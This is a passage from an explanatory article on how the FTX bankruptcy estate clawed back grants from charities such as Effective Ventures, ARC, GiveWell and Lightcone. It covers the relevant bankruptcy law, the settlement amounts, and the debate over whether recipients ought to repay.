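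A recipient that acted in good faith can keep the money only to the extent that it "gave value to the debtor". Section 548 defines value as property, or as paying or securing a debt. A charity that spent its grant on AI safety research did what the donor wanted but gave FTX no property, so its good faith is not enough. A startup that sold shares to FTX has a better defence, because it gave something that the estate could sell.

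Congress added some protection for charities in 1998. An estate can't reclaim a gift to a qualifying charity as constructively fraudulent if the gift was at most 15% of the donor's gross income for that year, or if a larger gift was in line with the donor's usual giving. But the donor must be "a natural person", which excludes Alameda and every other FTX company. The rule also doesn't apply when the donor intended to defraud creditors. It covers only gifts to charities and public bodies, so the students and independent researchers the fund supported could not have relied on it.

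Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, thinks Congress should have included companies and foundations among the protected donors. Another forum user replied that this would not have helped in a case like FTX's, because the intent to defraud would still remove the protection.

Under section 550, the estate can recover a payment from the first recipient or from anyone who later received the money. A later recipient can keep the money if it gave value, acted in good faith and did not know that the estate could undo the original payment. The value need not have gone to the bankrupt company, so a researcher who did paid work for a charity that FTX had funded may have a defence that the charity lacks.

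The estate generally had until 11 November 2024, two years after the bankruptcy filing, to sue. A forum post, *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, warned that people outside the United States with large grants might still face some risk in their own countries, but said this was probably "more of a hypothetical risk than a real one".

### Whose money the Foundation gave away

Sections 544 and 548 apply only to property in which the bankrupt company had an interest. The FTX Foundation's non-profit was a separate legal entity, so a grantee could argue that its grant was the Foundation's money and that the estate had no claim to it. This argument is much weaker for anyone whose grant came directly from an FTX company, as 1Day Sooner's first grant came from North Dimension.

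The estate can try to recover even grants that the Foundation paid itself. It would have to undo the transfer from the FTX companies to the Foundation, for which the companies got nothing in return, and then use section 550 to recover the money from the grantee. The grantee would have to show that it gave value. Its defense might be stronger if the Foundation had mixed FTX's money with other people's, or if a board member's donor-advised fund had paid the grant, because the estate would then have to trace where the money came from. The settlements described below left undecided whether the estate could recover grants this way.

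### The examiner's $70 million

A court-appointed examiner reported in May 2024 that the estate had collected about $70 million from more than 50 non-profits without going to court. This is the best total for recoveries, and it comes from a passage of the report that Open Philanthropy quoted on the Effective Altruism Forum. Sullivan & Cromwell, the estate's main law firm, had given the examiner a list of more than 1,200 donations by the FTX Group.

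This $70 million covers donations from the whole FTX Group, including gifts unrelated to the Future Fund, so it should not be subtracted from what the fund paid. It happens to equal the low end of the plausible range for the fund's payments, $70 million to $100 million, but this does not mean the estate recovered all the fund's money. A better comparison is FTX's $190 million of donations to all charitable causes, which Aceso Under Glass' *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite* counts separately from $93 million of political donations. The estate had recovered about 37% of that $190 million, or a larger share if FTX never sent some of it.

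The lawyers started with the largest donations and worked down. They decided the smallest weren't worth pursuing, but the examiner gave no cut-off. Open Philanthropy knew of many recipients of less than $50,000 who had received clawback letters. One forum commenter estimated that the estate's lawyers charged up to $2,000 an hour, so 25 hours of work would use up a $50,000 grant. The estate had little to gain from these cases, because the Future Fund's awards of that size totaled only about $2 million by June 2022.

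Nobody seems to have published a later total. The estate was still considering further steps when the examiner reported, and at least one settlement, Lightcone's, came afterwards.

### What individual recipients repaid

The largest known repayment came from Effective Ventures, a British and an American charity that together housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and several other projects. In December 2023, its *EV updates* announced that the two charities had paid the estate $26,786,503, everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

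The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, gave the much smaller figure of $4,246,503.16 in its report on the British charity. Both figures are right, because the Commission's inquiry did not cover the American charity. Habryka had pointed out from court papers that the American charity was settling for about $22.5 million, and the two amounts add up to the announced total. Batycka's *FTX-backed charity returns $27m following Bankman-Fried's fraud revelation* wrongly credited the whole sum to the British charity. The Commission concluded its inquiry in May 2024. It had taken no part in the settlement, which the British charity chose after independent legal advice.

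The American charity kept about $2.7 million it received in 2018 and 2019. Most of the 2018 payments were more than four years old when FTX filed for bankruptcy, and the 2019 payments were tiny. The charity therefore returned all its 2022 money, but only about 89% of the total it had received from FTX.

Good faith also did little to protect Effective Ventures, which had not given value in exchange for the money. The law firm Mintz, which it hired to investigate its relationship with FTX, found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known of the fraud. Effective Ventures still returned the full amount it had received in 2022.

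The settlement also gives a rough check on what the Future Fund had paid. By June 2022 the fund had awarded about $29 million to Longview and the Centre for Effective Altruism. According to a breakdown of the American charity's share, most of it was for those two, but about $4 million was for other projects. Even if all the British charity's money was for Longview and the Centre, they had received at most $23 million through Effective Ventures. The other $6 million or so was probably still unpaid, unless it went through another organisation.

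The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which supports researchers working on existential risk, went through settlement proceedings over returning its FTX money. It shared the outcome on the forum because other grantees might face similar claims. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety group, decided to return its money before anyone sued it. In *Funding from FTX* (2022), ARC promised to set aside its $1.25 million grant, most of which it hadn't spent. It returned the money in 2024, minus legal and administrative costs.

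GiveWell, which recommends charities that save or improve lives cheaply, received FTX money indirectly. FTX had given money to the New Venture Fund, which passed $1.5 million to GiveWell, and GiveWell sent it to its top charities in May 2022. The estate proposed that GiveWell and the New Venture Fund each repay half, less costs. GiveWell returned $625,000 from its unrestricted funds in May 2024, and in exchange the estate could not pursue the charities that had received the money.

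In October 2023 the estate asked the court for a subpoena against the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). FTX had sent the center at least $6.5 million in 2022, and the estate wanted details of the payments and any contracts. This request for information does not show that the center refused to repay the money. The outcome does not appear to be public.

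### The lawsuit against Lightcone

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) was the legal home of Lightcone, which runs LessWrong and a conference venue in Berkeley. On 13 May 2024, the estate sued CFAR, Lightcone, the FTX Foundation and the company that owns the venue, according to the Delaware Bankruptcy Court docket for *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024).

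According to Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on 'right-wing' conference venue* (2024), the estate claimed that FTX had sent CFAR a $2 million grant in March 2022 and another $2.9 million in 14 transfers up to October. The estate also said that FTX had lent $1 million for a deposit on the venue, a former hotel, and that nobody had repaid it. It accused CFAR of ignoring its letters for months in 2023.

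Habryka disputed much of this. He put the grants at about $4 million and said Lightcone had spent almost all of the money by the time of the collapse, mainly on offices, LessWrong and a forum for AI alignment research. He denied that any FTX money had helped buy the venue. He said the $1 million deposit had stayed with an escrow company, which holds money for the parties to a sale, and that the company had been trying to return it. The purchase went through on 4 November 2022, a week before FTX filed for bankruptcy. By the time the deposit was due back, his contacts at FTX had gone.

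He admitted leaving some of the letters unanswered. Every bankruptcy lawyer he interviewed had advised him to wait, which he later thought was "kind of a mistake". Before the lawsuit, Lightcone had offered the estate roughly $700,000 to $900,000, which he said the estate turned down without a counter-offer.

The case had ended in a settlement by late 2024. In Lightcone Infrastructure's *The Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Habryka wrote that Lightcone had paid the estate $1.7 million, "around half" of its FTX funding. That is about 43% if the grants came to $4 million. Legal fees took another 15%. Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's parent organisation provided the $1.7 million, partly as an advance. Tallinn would halve his future donations to Lightcone until he had withheld $1.29 million.

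Lightcone paid a smaller share than Effective Ventures or ARC, although it was the only one of the three that went to court. Lightcone had little money left for the estate to take, while ARC still had most of its grant in the bank. Effective Ventures had donors who agreed to let their money go towards the settlement.

### Whether recipients ought to have repaid

ARC thought its grant "morally (if not legally)" belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. The argument is that Bankman-Fried had no right to give away money he had taken from other people, even to a good cause. Some university researchers acted on the same view, or out of fear of legal action. The American Bankruptcy Institute describes them as trying to repay their grants before anyone could order them to.

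The case for not returning a grant is stronger when the recipient has already spent it. Lightcone had spent its grants as agreed with the fund, and by early 2023 it had run out of money. Habryka said he would probably have returned the grants if he could, and that he had unsuccessfully asked Open Philanthropy for money to do so. ARC also thought it was harder to decide whether groups should return grants they had spent on projects they would not otherwise have started.

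A grantee that has already spent its grant usually has to repay it with somebody else's money, so donors who had no part in the fraud were compensating its victims. GiveWell used donations it could have spent on something else, and Tallinn's contribution reduced his later support for Lightcone.

One of Habryka's critics on the forum answered that the charity had at least got some use out of the money, while the victims "got $0 out of the transaction". FTX made all its payments to Lightcone within about seven months. The critic also worried that if the law protected gifts that recent, the owner of a failing company could give large sums to favourite charities and leave the creditors with nothing.

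These are good reasons for a charity to return unspent money, and for the law to let an estate ask for the rest, but they don't show that a charity has to close to repay every dollar. The estate's settlements were roughly consistent with this, since it accepted less than full repayment from Lightcone and let GiveWell deduct costs.

### What "full" repayment meant

Creditors did much better than was expected in November 2022. In May 2024 the estate said it owed about $11.2 billion and would have $14.5 billion to $16.3 billion to distribute, according to Euronews' *FTX says it will return money to most crypto customers* (2024). It planned to pay the claims in full and then pay most creditors interest of 9% a year, as far as the money allowed. Most customers could expect about 118% of what their accounts were worth when FTX filed for bankruptcy, or roughly that balance plus two years' interest.

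These forecasts were in dollars and based on November 2022 prices, when crypto was very cheap. Bitcoin's price had more than tripled by May 2024. At three times the old price, a customer who received 118% could buy back only about 39% of the bitcoin in the account. Marginal Revolution's *FTX Customers Poised to Recover All Funds Lost in Collapse* (2024) noted that customers had missed these gains. The estate didn't have the gains to give them because, according to a statement quoted in Blocktrainer's *FTX customers to get all their money back plus interest*, FTX at its collapse held only 0.1% of the bitcoin that customers believed it held.

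Much of the estate's money came from investments. Ray's team sold about two-thirds of FTX's Anthropic shares for $884 million, more than twelve times what it had collected from charities by then. The $70 million from charities was less than half a percent of what the estate expected to distribute. Without it, the estate would still have expected to pay every claim in full, but it would have paid less interest.

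This weakens the moral case for repayment, though only in hindsight. Effective Ventures settled five months before the estate published its forecast, and recipients who settled in 2023 could not be sure how much customers would get. Some of the benefit also went to people who had never been FTX customers. Fortune's *FTX customers will get their money back and more* (2024) quoted a broker who bought claims for some of the largest hedge funds. But customers who had held bitcoin were still far worse off than if FTX had kept their coins, so extra money for creditors wasn't simply a windfall.

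The legal effect of full repayment is less clear. Some bankruptcy lawyers thought it would make clawbacks harder to win in cases without intentional fraud. But the test under section 548 is whether the company was insolvent on the date of the transfer, and a later rise in the value of its investments doesn't settle that. The estate continued to drop some claims, and in July 2025 it agreed to dismiss six lawsuits over about $28.75 million in political donations (Wittenberg, 2025, *FTX Ends 6 Suits Over Political Donations In Ch. 11*).

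### The Rheingans-Yoo case

A 2026 dispute involving an effective altruist charity was over a payment from the estate, not a clawback. Ross Rheingans-Yoo, a former employee whom Bankman-Fried had recruited, claimed $650,000 in bonus pay from the estate as a creditor and wanted it to go to 1Day Sooner. The estate objected and lost in the Delaware bankruptcy court in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Trust to Appeal Over Ex-Employee's Donation of Bonus Pay* (2026).

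In a clawback, the estate demands the return of money that a company paid before it went bankrupt. This dispute was instead about whether the estate had to pay a debt, and the $650,000 was neither a Future Fund grant nor money recovered from one. The estate filed a notice of appeal to the federal district court on 22 January, and no result seems to have been reported since.
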